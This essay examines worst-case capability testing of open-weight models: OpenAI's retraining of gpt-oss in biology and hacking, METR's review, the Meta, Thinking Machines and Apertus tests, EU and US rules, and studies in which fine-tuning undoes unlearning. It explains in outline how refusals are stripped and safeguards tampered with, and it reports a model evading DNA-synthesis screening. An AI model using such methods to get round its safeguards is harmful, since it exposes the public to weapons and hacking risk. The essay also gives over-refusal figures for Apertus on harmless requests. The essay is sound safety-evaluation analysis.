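The researchers trained the second copy of gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, competition puzzles in which a player breaks into a program or deciphers a file to find a hidden piece of text. These challenges were at high school or college level, or had no stated level, and the researchers kept the professional ones for the final test. The model worked at a command line with common hacking tools installed, and it could browse the web. The researchers blocked every site they could find that contained solutions, and saw no cheating.

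Training raised the score on the professional challenges by less than the margin of error. A challenge counts as solved if the model succeeds at least once in 12 attempts. On this measure, OpenAI reports that the retrained copy scored three percentage points below o3, which it did not retrain for the comparison.

OpenAI also used five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker has to chain several steps together, such as stealing a password from one machine to get into another. They are closer to a real intrusion than a puzzle is, but simpler than a company's network. No model completed any of them without help. The two documents differ on whether any model succeeded with hints, which gave it a rough plan. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that all models scored zero unless they had hints, which implies some successes with them, but the model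 card reports that no model solved a range even with hints. The paper's results are for a near-final version of gpt-oss and the card's are for the released one, which may explain the difference.

The researchers also tried to raise the scores by fine-tuning gpt-oss on successful solutions from an internal forerunner of o3 and, separately, by having it propose several next moves at each step and pick the best. None of the extra methods added more than four percentage points, and none would have brought the model up to o3's scores.

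An attacker can also simply try again. To estimate how much this would help, the researchers fitted a curve to the results they had:

share solved within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α).

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α reflects how independent the attempts are, with 1 meaning fully independent. In practice, a model that misinterprets a puzzle tends to misinterpret it again, so α is lower and each further attempt adds less. With invented numbers, a 10% chance per attempt would give a 75% chance of at least one success after 14 independent attempts, but reaching 75% would take 174 attempts if α were 0.5.

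The fitted curve for the professional challenges reaches 75% at 367 attempts. The researchers call this estimate naive because it extends the curve well beyond ordinary use of the model. The number is more reassuring for some targets than for others. Someone using their own computers to search public source code for flaws could tolerate hundreds of failures, but someone attacking a live system would probably set off alarms long before the 367th attempt. A threshold for cyber skill would therefore have to specify how many attempts the attacker gets.

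### Why biology gained and cybersecurity did not

Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and using the browser, neither of which helped in cybersecurity. The original model never refused OpenAI's cyber tests, so refusals were not hiding any ability. Even after training with a browser, the model did not try to browse in 74% of cases, and what it found online helped in only 4%. Browsing may be useful for a biology question that depends on an obscure published fact, but the cybersecurity puzzles are each built around a particular program, and their answers are usually not online once the solution sites are blocked.

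The model's failures in cybersecurity also came mostly from weaknesses that would affect any long task on a computer. It spent too long on slow commands, gave up on promising approaches, made errors in using its tools and ignored hints. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss heavily on long computer tasks, so the researchers were not surprised that brief training in cybersecurity changed little.

The result conflicts less than it seems to with the expectation that reinforcement learning adds new skill more easily in computer intrusion, where checking is automatic, than in laboratory work. Much of the biology gain came from knowledge the model already had but had refused to use, or from information it looked up. In protocol debugging, where OpenAI tried hardest to teach a missing skill, the model still trailed the experts. The intrusion training also used only 264 puzzles. The study is good evidence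 that a modest amount of extra practice did little for this model, but it doesn't show what tens of thousands of realistic exercises would do.

The results also help show which version of a model an authority should test. In biology, a copy of gpt-oss trained not to refuse and given a good browser would probably have shown most of what the fully retrained copy did. In cybersecurity, testing the released model was enough. Both results depended on how thoroughly OpenAI had trained the model beforehand, and an attacker could add more capability to a less finished model.

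### What the study left out

The researchers acknowledge that their tests may have fallen short of the worst case. Their training data were small and covered the hazardous fields unevenly. In cybersecurity, for instance, they had many cryptography puzzles but no real, previously unknown software flaws. They gave the model only basic tools, although other groups had already improved results with software that divides an attack among several cooperating copies of a model. They also did not try combining gpt-oss with other models.

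The most important step OpenAI's researchers left out was putting back the documents that the company had filtered from the original training text. They accept that doing so might have raised the biology scores further, because harmful skills often depend more on knowledge than on reasoning. When Maiwald and colleagues experimented with protein models, returning the withheld material restored the lost ability.

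There is some indirect evidence that the gain would be small. Besides filtering gpt-oss's training data, OpenAI had roughly halved the text from several biology collections. It had not done this for o4-mini, a closed-weight model that performs about as well as gpt-oss on general tests. The researchers removed o4-mini's refusals in the same way and found that the two models did about equally well in biology. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* takes this as a hint that attackers could not gain much quickly by training gpt-oss on more biology text. But the comparison is weak evidence about the filtered documents, because a model trained on half of a collection has probably still learned most of its main ideas, whereas a filter is meant to remove some material completely.

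The researchers did not retrain the rival open-weight models, Qwen 3, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek's model, and mostly gave them no browser. They concede that this understates what attackers could do with those models. The bias makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals, so it does not weaken the claim that the release added little risk. But the study did not measure how dangerous the other models could become.

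o3 had no retraining in biology either. The researchers used a refusal-stripped version of it, as a stand-in for what someone might extract from a closed-weight model by evading its safeguards. That retrained gpt-oss still came out at or below o3 on nearly every test is thus a fairly strong finding about how the two models compare. Whether o3 itself could have crossed the threshold after similar retraining is a separate question, which the study did not address.

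OpenAI presented the work more cautiously over time. In August 2025 the company wrote that the results "contributed to our decision to release the model". In the 2026 ICLR conference version, it dropped this statement from the abstract and concluded instead that the "net new harm from releasing gpt-oss is limited". Both versions cover one model and one set of tests. To avoid helping attackers, OpenAI published only an outline of its training methods and kept the retrained weights private, so outside researchers cannot repeat the experiment exactly.

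### METR's review

Before it finished the study, OpenAI asked three outside parties to comment on its methods: METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. They received an early draft and non-public details of the training data, and had an hour to question OpenAI's researchers. They submitted 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11.

METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations and published its own account. OpenAI required each recommendation to concern catastrophic risk and to involve either better elicitation or additional tests. OpenAI also had to be able to carry it out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. These terms ruled out some of the most useful possible advice, such as commissioning a large new data set from biologists, which would take far longer. The researchers themselves list small data sets as a limitation of the study.

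METR also did its review before OpenAI ran the main experiments on gpt-oss. It saw transcripts and preliminary scores from a maliciously fine-tuned version of o4-mini, and OpenAI took its comments into account in the gpt-oss experiments. METR later read the published paper to see what had changed. It did not test gpt-oss itself and gave no opinion on whether OpenAI should release the weights.

OpenAI says it adopted 9 of METR's 17 recommendations. METR's table lists 8 as implemented, and METR counts one more as partly addressed. OpenAI adopted five of the seven recommendations on elicitation and two of the six additional tests that METR proposed. METR had marked six items as highly urgent and judged that OpenAI at least partly addressed all of them.

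Some of the advice changed the study materially. METR paid particular attention to ProtocolQA because o3 had beaten the expert baseline on OpenAI's three other biology tests, so a model's ProtocolQA score could decide whether it counted as High. After METR asked for checks on the test's reliability, OpenAI found that an earlier version had overestimated performance, corrected it and reran every model. The training set of protocols with inserted errors also followed from a METR recommendation, and it gave the model more practice for ProtocolQA.

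OpenAI rejected some of the reviewers' other proposals. One was to strengthen elicitation by having the model produce several answers on every test and selecting the best. OpenAI had partly tried this and expected little gain from doing it on every test. Another was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for High because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying that no other test provided the same warning sign.

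METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval before it could publish. METR says the agreement did not change its conclusions but did lead to one material edit. When discussing how OpenAI explained its thresholds, METR had compared the published paper with an earlier draft. OpenAI asked METR to remove the comparison because OpenAI considers drafts confidential. A regulator could hardly accept such terms, since the company whose model is under review would control part of the record.

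### The thresholds OpenAI did not publish

METR's remaining concern was what score would lead OpenAI to classify a model as High. It had asked for clear criteria, such as which expert baselines a model would need to exceed, and the reasons for them. OpenAI answered that it decides through "a holistic process that includes eval results, threat models, available safeguards, and more". When METR raised the point again after publication, OpenAI replied that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning levels it set before seeing the results. It did not disclose the levels, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them.

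The model card gives the 80th-percentile expert score of 36.4% as an indicative threshold for TroubleshootingBench, and it gives human baselines for other tests, but outsiders cannot see how the results are combined. Retrained gpt-oss scored higher than experts on long-form questions about biological threats and lower than them on debugging protocols, and the published criteria don't make clear whether a model with that mixture of scores counts as High.

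The study is an incomplete model for approval under the rule S + m < T. OpenAI published evidence about the score S, but no explicit margin m and no threshold T for biology as a whole. Instead, it compared retrained gpt-oss with o3, which it had already judged to be below High, and found that gpt-oss did no better overall. This argument is valid but limited, because the distance between o3 and the threshold is unknown. METR describes o3 as close to the threshold. If so, an attacker who did somewhat better than OpenAI's team could push gpt-oss past it.

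An undisclosed threshold can still be a real constraint if the company set it in good faith and sticks to it, but nobody outside the company can confirm either. METR would prefer developers to publish their thresholds and keep them fixed from one release to the next. It recognises that new tests make this awkward. As a compromise, it suggests that developers update their thresholds regularly but show them to the public or to outside reviewers before running any test that uses them.

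### How far the frontier has moved since o3

o3 is a 2025 model, and by 2026 it was no longer a useful measure of the most capable systems. In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the four subjects it had used for gpt-oss. The model scored 52.0% on virology troubleshooting, 56.2% on molecular biology, 64.7% on work with human pathogens and 53.2% on rare specialist knowledge. SecureBio ranked it above all the human experts on all four tests. Experts often answered only some of the questions, however, and one who answered just two did better than the model on the specialist test.

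OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited group in June 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives it 68% on the specialist test, about nine points more than GPT-5.5, and places it above every human expert on all four tests. These figures can't exactly measure progress since gpt-oss because the tests have changed. The specialist test grew from 70 questions to 96, and the full virology test has 322 questions, some with images, whereas gpt-oss answered 101 text-only questions.

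SecureBio also tested a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with its refusals removed on practical tasks. One task was to get past the software that companies making DNA to order use to screen for dangerous sequences. The launch version refused outright. The version without refusals set a record, usually finding a known method that defeats one commercial program but would be inconvenient for an attacker to use. SecureBio's biologists found that the model gave experts meaningful help on work with both peaceful and harmful uses, though its limited judgement meant it needed human direction.

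In their 2025 paper, OpenAI's researchers expected that even small open-weight models might eventually reach the High threshold if progress continued at a similar pace. A developer repeating the study with a 2026-strength model could not rely on the model scoring below o3. The developer would have to compare the result with the High threshold directly, and outsiders could check that comparison only if they knew what the threshold was.

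## Which developers and governments use or require such tests?

OpenAI appears to be the only developer that has published an attempt to add hazardous skills to an open-weight model before releasing it. Thinking Machines and Switzerland's Apertus project tested copies of their models with the refusals removed, and Meta tested its Code World Model without retraining it. Among governments, the European Union comes closest to requiring such a test. Its code of practice lists fine-tuning as an elicitation method but covers only the largest models. The United States has a voluntary testing framework, which reportedly exempts open-weight models.

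### Meta's assumption about the attacker

In 2025 Meta released Code World Model (CWM), an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters that writes code and reasons about it. The technical paper, *CWM* (2025), summarises the safety tests, and Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (version of May 2026) gives the details. Meta ran no tests in which a user retrains the model to get past its safety training or to make it more harmful. Its stated reason is the assumption that "a potential malicious user is not an expert in large language model development".

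This is a weak reason for leaving fine-tuning out of a decision about open weights. A user with no such expertise can download a copy that a specialist has already retrained. Meta's list of threats also includes highly skilled actors working on high-impact biological weapons, and such a group could probably find someone who knows how to fine-tune a model. Meta calls fine-tuning a valuable direction, citing OpenAI's work on gpt-oss, and says it plans to try it in future evaluations.

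Meta argued more convincingly that CWM was no more capable than models people could already download. It compared CWM with gpt-oss-120b, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and its own Llama 4 Maverick. Given ten attempts of up to 15 minutes at each of 40 professional-level hacking puzzles, CWM and Qwen3-Coder each solved 10, gpt-oss 11 and Llama 7. None of the four took over any of ten practice machines, even though the testers told them what kinds of weakness to look for and supplied the answer whenever a model failed an intermediate step. In biology and chemistry, CWM generally scored no higher than the others. Meta concluded that the release was unlikely to add meaningfully to existing risks and rated CWM "moderate", a level at which its policy allows release.

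The comparison would settle the question of marginal risk if retraining improved all four models about equally, but nobody tested whether it does. Suppose CWM and a rival both score 25 before retraining, and the same retraining raises the rival to 30 and CWM to 45. Comparing the original models would not reveal that difference. Such a gap is plausible for a model built specially for code, since computer intrusion relies on code.

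Refusals may also have affected the scores. Meta's testers noticed that gpt-oss sometimes described in general terms how to solve a puzzle without trying to solve it, and they suspected that its safety training was the cause. If refusals lowered gpt-oss's score, the model was more capable than the score suggested, which somewhat strengthens the claim that CWM added little. But the baseline would then have partly measured how readily each model complied. Meta acknowledges that a fuller evaluation would use fine-tuning to bring out the missing behaviour.

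Meta released another open-weight model in August 2026. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes it as a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from Meta's larger Muse, meaning that Meta trained it to imitate Muse. The model card, Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, covers chemical and biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, and rates the chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower. Such a rating is hard to interpret for a model that anyone can retrain, unless the developer also says which version the testers measured.

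### Inkling with its refusals removed

Thinking Machines, an American AI company, released Inkling on 15 July 2026. The model has 975 billion parameters, far more than CWM, but uses only 41 billion of them to process each token. The company accepts in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that it cannot rely on refusals as a lasting safeguard once the weights are public. It therefore fine-tuned copies of Inkling and a smaller model, Inkling-Small, to comply with harmful requests, then ran its tests of hazardous knowledge and skill on them.

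Thinking Machines calls its test adversarial fine-tuning to elicit worst-case capabilities, but it describes training the copies only to comply with requests, with no practice in biology or hacking. This removed their refusals without the full retraining that OpenAI did. If an approval rule required "adversarial fine-tuning" without specifying the training, a developer could satisfy it with the cheaper test. Thinking Machines sells a fine-tuning service called Tinker, so it had the software and staff to go further, though it would still have needed training material in the hazardous fields.

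The company said the altered copies provided no new help with weapons or cyber tasks and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. It published no scores for the copies and did not report whether it had also removed the refusals from the rival models. If it had not, the comparison was strict for Inkling, because only Inkling's refusals had been removed.

Four outside organisations also tested the model before release. FAR.AI looked for hazardous abilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Apollo Research examined scheming and sabotage, Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI studied conversations with vulnerable users. They found that the model did not meaningfully increase real-world risk over existing open-weight models or, where they assessed safeguards, that its safeguards were not meaningfully weaker. It is not clear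 from the published account whether FAR.AI used the refusal-stripped copies.

Thinking Machines based its decision to release Inkling mainly on marginal risk. Its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) concludes that Inkling presents no material uplift beyond what open-weight models already provide. The card's general benchmarks make this plausible. On graduate-level science questions, Inkling scored 87.2%, while the Chinese open-weight models Kimi K2.6, GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored between 88.8% and 91.1%. On a test of command-line work, Inkling scored 63.8% and GLM 5.2 scored 82.7%.

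Thinking Machines also outlines a staged release that resembles a series of gates. A developer would first offer a model to a limited group over the internet, then to the public with monitoring, and might eventually release the weights. A hosted fine-tuning service could come in between, letting customers retrain the model while the developer monitored them and could cut off their access. The developer would widen access at each step only if the evidence supported it. Thinking Machines has not yet specified what evidence would be enough or what result would stop the process, but it plans to publish stop conditions later.

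### Apertus and a manual test that can block release

The Swiss project Apertus, led by the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the national supercomputing centre, released version 1.5 in October 2026 in two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Its developers publish the training data, software and intermediate versions as well as the final weights. In *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) evaluated the models' dangerous capabilities separately from their refusals, which anyone can remove after release.

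Apertus's refusals are especially easy to get around because the project also publishes copies saved before the main safety training, so someone who finds the final version too cautious can download an earlier one instead of retraining the model. On a set made up mostly of requests that look harmful but aren't, the 8-billion-parameter model refused 3.6% at an early stage of fine-tuning and 81.5% after the last stage.

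For each release candidate, the team made a copy edited to remove refusals and tested it by hand alongside the original. They tested in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian, which was included as an example of a language with less training text. A single risk that is both likely and severe can block a release. The head of safety and security makes a recommendation that informs the final decision.

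Three outside bodies had early access to the model. Spiez Laboratory, part of the Swiss civil protection office, tested for abilities related to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The defence ministry's Cyber-Defence Campus assessed the overall risk, and the security firm Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland tested offensive hacking. Xu and colleagues report giving external evaluators the copies of the model that don't refuse requests. Governments are rarely this directly involved in testing an open-weight model, although the project, not the ministry, decided on the release.

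In the weapons test, the altered copies produced realistic-looking instructions, but Xu and colleagues found that none were sufficient on their own for someone working at home, and none went beyond what is on the web. Orange Cyberdefense found that the model was of limited use for attacks and performed well below other common open-weight models. It also produced fixed-format output too unreliably for an attacker to automate it. The safety team allowed the release. It describes the model's limited ability, more than its refusals, as the main defence against malicious use.

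The test assumed a moderately sophisticated attacker trying to make a weapon at home. The team's own tests excluded biological weapons because they require specialised equipment, and nuclear weapons because their components are hard to obtain. Xu and colleagues consider such tests important for frontier models but not a priority for a medium-sized one. These exclusions are reasonable for Apertus, but an authority approving much more capable models could not adopt them. The report also does not describe any attempt to train the model in a hazardous field. The project keeps its detailed criteria private because they could help malicious users, but it offers the review report on request.

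### Untested models set the baseline

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that sort text according to a written safety policy. They are fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss, and OpenAI reasoned that its earlier worst-case estimates still applied because it had added no biology or cybersecurity data. This is sensible for a narrow adaptation of an already tested model, and an approval rule would need a similar provision to avoid repeating the full test for every minor variant.

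Mistral, Nvidia, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu (the developer of GLM) do not appear to have published a test in which they retrained an open-weight model to be as dangerous as possible. They may have run such tests privately, but without published results, outsiders don't know how capable these companies' models become after retraining.

This weakens the marginal-risk argument for other developers. Meta and Thinking Machines each justified a release by pointing to models already available, and the strongest of those come from developers with no published tests of this kind. The developer that tests least can therefore raise the level that others treat as acceptable. The baseline can also rise in small steps. If each new model scored three points above the best existing one, every developer could call its own addition small, and ten releases would raise the level by 30 points without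 any model failing. A fixed threshold would prevent this, but it might also block a release when a more dangerous model was already free to download.

### The European code

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. OpenAI and Mistral signed the code, which is voluntary, and Meta refused.

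The code's safety and security chapter is more specific than the Act about elicitation, the process of drawing out a model's capabilities during testing. Signatories must use methods that are at least state of the art and that reduce the risk of underestimating the model or being deceived by it. The chapter's examples include fine-tuning, better prompts, tools, and more computing power while the model works on an answer. Testers must also at least match the elicitation that relevant malicious users could realistically achieve.

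The code gives fine-tuning only as an example, so it does not require it in every case. But fine-tuning is hard to leave out for an open-weight model, because testers must match malicious users and any capable attacker could retrain the model. How far testers must go depends on which attacker the developer considers relevant. A developer that assumed a user with no machine learning skills, as Meta did for CWM, could argue for much less testing than one that assumed a well-funded expert, as OpenAI did. The code is unclear on whether testers must try to add new skills to the model or may stop once they have removed its refusals.

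The code also contains something close to the rule S + m < T. Signatories define levels of risk in advance and decide which are acceptable. They must leave a safety margin, partly to allow for tests that fail to reveal everything the model can do. A bad result can stop a release and, in principle, further development, because a signatory that finds the risk unacceptable may not continue developing, selling or using the model until it has reduced the risk.

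But developers choose their own thresholds and margins and judge their own results. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and ultimately require a developer to restrict or withdraw it. Withdrawal would do little once the weights were public, so for an open-weight model the developer's decision before release matters most. The Act does not require the Commission to approve that decision.

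Size also limits the code's reach. Training gpt-oss-120b took only about half the computing at which the Act presumes systemic risk. The larger Apertus model learned from about 17 trillion tokens in all. The usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token gives

6 × 70 billion × 17 trillion ≈ 7 × 10²⁴,

which is also below the line. The Commission can designate smaller models if they are capable enough, but without such a designation neither developer would have owed these tests under the Act. Both models would exceed the 10²⁴ limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, so a restart under that treaty would need testing rules for models that European law mostly leaves alone.

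The EU AI Act treats open-weight models with systemic risk much like closed ones. It exempts free and open-source models from some paperwork, but not if they pose systemic risk.

### The American framework and its reported exemption

The American framework follows from President Trump's order of 2 June 2026. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that the order asks developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, down from 90 days in earlier drafts. The order covers only models that pass a threshold on a classified benchmark. The National Security Agency sets the threshold in consultation with other officials, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

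The benchmark measures hacking ability. David Sacks, who advised the president on AI, said the order was meant only for models that are a meaningful step up in cyber capabilities, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, not for incremental updates. A model with dangerous biological knowledge but ordinary hacking skills could therefore fall outside the review.

The White House finalised the framework in August without publishing it. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy, who said that it would not apply to open-source or open-weight models. The review would focus on the leading products of American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. In this account, the exemption applies to open models generally, including those from outside the United States.

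One argument for the exemption is that a voluntary review might delay American open-weight models without affecting their main competitors, since a Chinese developer would be unlikely to submit a model to the National Security Agency. Open-weight models were also less capable than the best closed ones when the White House drew up the framework, but a capability threshold would already leave out weaker models, open or closed. The exemption therefore makes a difference only once an open-weight model passes the threshold, and releasing such a model could make a serious hacking tool public with no way to recall it.

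CBS News reported on 10 September, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, that the White House had not yet released the framework. On 13 October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the public still did not know which models it covers. The only evidence for the exemption is therefore anonymous accounts from August. Conner calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system, although the order disclaims any licensing. If he is right, companies may feel unable to refuse, but outsiders still could not check the criteria they were complying with.

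The order's public terms do not commit the government to fine-tuning any model. Officials can run a benchmark by sending questions to a model and reading its answers, but to fine-tune it they need either the weights or a developer willing to do the work. Thirty days would probably be enough to remove a model's refusals and train it on existing material, but not to commission much new material from experts.

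Developers have separate testing agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. When Trump signed the order, OpenAI called for a law making CAISI's tests compulsory for the most powerful models. The Decoder suggests that OpenAI has business as well as safety reasons for this, since compulsory reviews favour large companies and could restrict cheaper Chinese open-weight models.

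In January 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, issued a second draft of its guidance on managing misuse risk. In it, NIST asks developers to consider how malicious actors might obtain and adapt a model, including through fine-tuning. Developers are not required to follow the guidance.

### State laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 20 times as many as gpt-oss-120b took. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk and test against them. When they release a new model, they must also publicly summarize their risk assessments and any role outside evaluators played. The law does not specify how developers must elicit a model's capabilities,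 limit how capable a model can be, or require state approval for a release. The required disclosures might still show whether a developer had retrained its model before testing it.

An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have gone further, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. It would have required developers to explain how their testing addressed the risk that someone could modify a model after training and cause critical harm. It would also have prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Together, these provisions would have come close to making release conditional on an assessment of fine-tuning risk, although the developer would have made that assessment and a court would have judged it afterwards.

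New York's legislature passed a similar prohibition in June 2025 as part of the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amended law takes effect in January 2027 and relies mainly on disclosure and incident reporting.

### What each test or rule could block

| Developer or rule | What testers do to the model | Whether a bad result blocks anything |
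|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, gpt-oss (2025) | Remove refusals, then train in biology and cybersecurity | Release, by the company's own decision; thresholds unpublished |
| Meta, Code World Model (2025) | Test the shipped model and compare it with other open-weight models | Release, under the company's own policy |
| Thinking Machines, Inkling (July 2026) | Remove refusals | Release, by the company's own decision; stop conditions still to come |
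| Apertus 1.5 (October 2026) | Remove refusals and give outside bodies access | Release, by the project's own decision |
| EU code of practice | Use state-of-the-art elicitation, with fine-tuning as an example | Development, release or use, if the signatory finds the risk unacceptable |
| US framework (August 2026) | Unpublished; a classified cyber benchmark decides which models it covers | Nothing by law; open-weight models reportedly exempt |
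| NIST draft guidance (January 2025) | Consider how attackers might adapt the model | Nothing |
| California and New York laws | Whatever method the developer chooses and discloses | Nothing automatically |

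## What does a passed test say about later misuse?

An authority that relies on a passed test infers from the testers' best score how capable attackers could make the model after approval, and from that capability how much harm they could do. The first inference can underestimate the risk because attackers may get more out of a model than the testers did, while the second can overestimate it because written tests seem to exaggerate how much a model helps a beginner in a laboratory.

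### Predicting attacks that the testers did not try

Researchers can study part of the problem by attacking the same model in several ways and checking whether one attack's result predicts another's. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* with an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. They used eight unlearning methods to suppress its knowledge of hazardous biology and saved eight copies at different stages of each method. They also included a copy published by the developers of TAR, for a total of 65 models.

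They attacked every model in eleven ways. Five changed only the prompt, which is all most customers of a closed-weight model can do. The other six tampered with the model itself, by disturbing its internal signals, deleting some of its weights, or fine-tuning it on harmless text or biology papers. The fine-tuning was light, using at most 128 examples and 16 steps.

The table shows accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, where guessing would score 25%. For each safeguard, it shows the score of the copy that best combined low knowledge of hazardous biology with general ability.

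| Version of Llama 3 | Before any attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM, another unlearning method | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

A tester who tried only prompts would have concluded that circuit breaking had removed the knowledge, because the best prompt recovered just two points, but tampering recovered 40. For six of the eight methods, a single step of fine-tuning raised the score by more than 25 points. TAR was the most resistant, but the TAR model could barely write fluently, so it would have been of little use to an attacker. On the original model, which had no suppressed knowledge to recover, prompts did slightly better than tampering. A careful test would therefore include both prompts and tampering.

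Che and colleagues then asked whether fine-tuning gives a cautious estimate of what prompts can achieve. They fine-tuned each model on biology text in two ways and took the better result. It matched or beat the best of five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute also contributed a prompt attack that was kept private from most of the team, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. Adding tampering results to the results of other prompt attacks also improved predictions of how well the strongest prompt attack would do, raising the correlation between predicted and actual success from 0.77 to 0.83.

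This is good evidence that even light fine-tuning usually reveals at least as much as prompts do, including prompts the testers have never seen. It is weaker evidence about open-weight models, because attackers can fine-tune those too. Che and colleagues held back only prompt attacks, so they did not test whether the results of 16 steps of fine-tuning predict what 10,000 steps, or a better method two years later, would achieve.

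The 65 models are also closely related. All of them derive from one small model, and most are snapshots from the same eight training runs. When the researchers repeated the work on nine models trained to refuse harmful requests, fine-tuning again tended to beat prompts, but the sample was too small to show whether success with one predicted success with the other. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit, could help broaden such comparisons. It runs many kinds of tampering under common rules and measures both harmfulness and general ability, so a tester can report the worst result of many attacks.

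### What changes after approval

The worst-case score W(B) already covers methods that nobody has invented yet, but a given sum of money buys more after approval as computing gets cheaper, researchers publish new data and techniques, and AI agents take over more of the engineering. The score that an attacker could reach with a million dollars therefore rises, while the testers' score S stays where it was on the day of the test.

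How fast a model's harmful capability rises with later fine-tuning depends on what the testers have already done, because fine-tuning recovers suppressed knowledge far more easily than it adds new skill. On TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI's test of unpublished laboratory procedures, the released gpt-oss-120b answered 23.0% of questions correctly. Removing refusals raised this to 23.7%, adding a browser to 24.6%, and further training in biology to 25.7%. The total gain of 2.7 points left the model more than ten points below the expert threshold.

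A test that removes refusals and restores suppressed knowledge therefore already includes the easiest gains. Later attackers would have to add skill to the model, which probably takes better training material or tools, and tools may improve faster. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) at RAND, an American research institute, found that AI agents could begin to operate specialised biological software. They think this could lower the expertise someone needs to use it, and they recommend testing whether agents can also carry out design work. A model that passed without such software might score higher with it, even with unchanged weights.

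Attackers may also need less expertise in machine learning. The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that once an AI agent can help with the engineering, getting past a safeguard depends mostly on cost. This is an argument rather than a measurement, but if it is right, some assumptions about attackers will quickly go out of date. For example, Meta assumed an inexpert user for its Code World Model in 2025, but by 2026 that user could have asked another model for help.

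### How common altered models are

Removing refusals already takes little skill. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* carries a May 2026 Financial Times investigation in which journalists used a free tool to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The tool's creator told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models since its release in 2025, and that these had been downloaded 13 million times. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

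The totals, which come from the creator, show that modification is common, but they count downloads rather than attacks. One person may download many models, and automated systems may fetch the same file repeatedly. Many users also have harmless reasons for wanting a model that refuses less, such as writing fiction or testing their own software.

RAND's researchers reached a similar conclusion when they tested several open-weight models in 2026. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biotechnology, said in an interview with RAND that removing the safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost" and that the models' capabilities were quite comparable to those of frontier models. But the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point considers removing refusals from the largest models uncertain and often damaging to performance. Guerra didn't name the models or give costs in the interview, so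 the two claims may be about models of different sizes.

### What happened to gpt-oss after its release

gpt-oss should be the best available case for checking a pass against later events, but more than a year after its release, nobody appears to have published a measurement of what modified copies can do in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI's estimate may have held up well, or someone may have exceeded it without reporting the result.

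The lack of a known attack with gpt-oss is also weak evidence that the model is safe, because no company can monitor everyone who runs it on their own computers. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* contrasts this with Claude, which runs on a system that Anthropic oversees. That oversight helped Anthropic discover that some people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and ban and report their accounts.

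An authority could fill part of the gap by repeating the original tests a year after release on the strongest modified copies it can find. The difference between the two scores would show whether the margin had been large enough. Even the tests before release are not yet normal practice among developers. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four evaluation practices the paper proposes, and most met none.

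Improvements made to a model after approval would matter more in a staged restart than they do now. Today, newer models soon overtake an open-weight release, so attackers have little reason to spend years improving an old one. Under a compute limit, an approved model could remain among the best available until the authority approved the next step, so people would have more time and reason to improve it. The authority could test the model again and delay the next step, but it could not recall the weights once they were released.

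### How far a pass should lower the estimate

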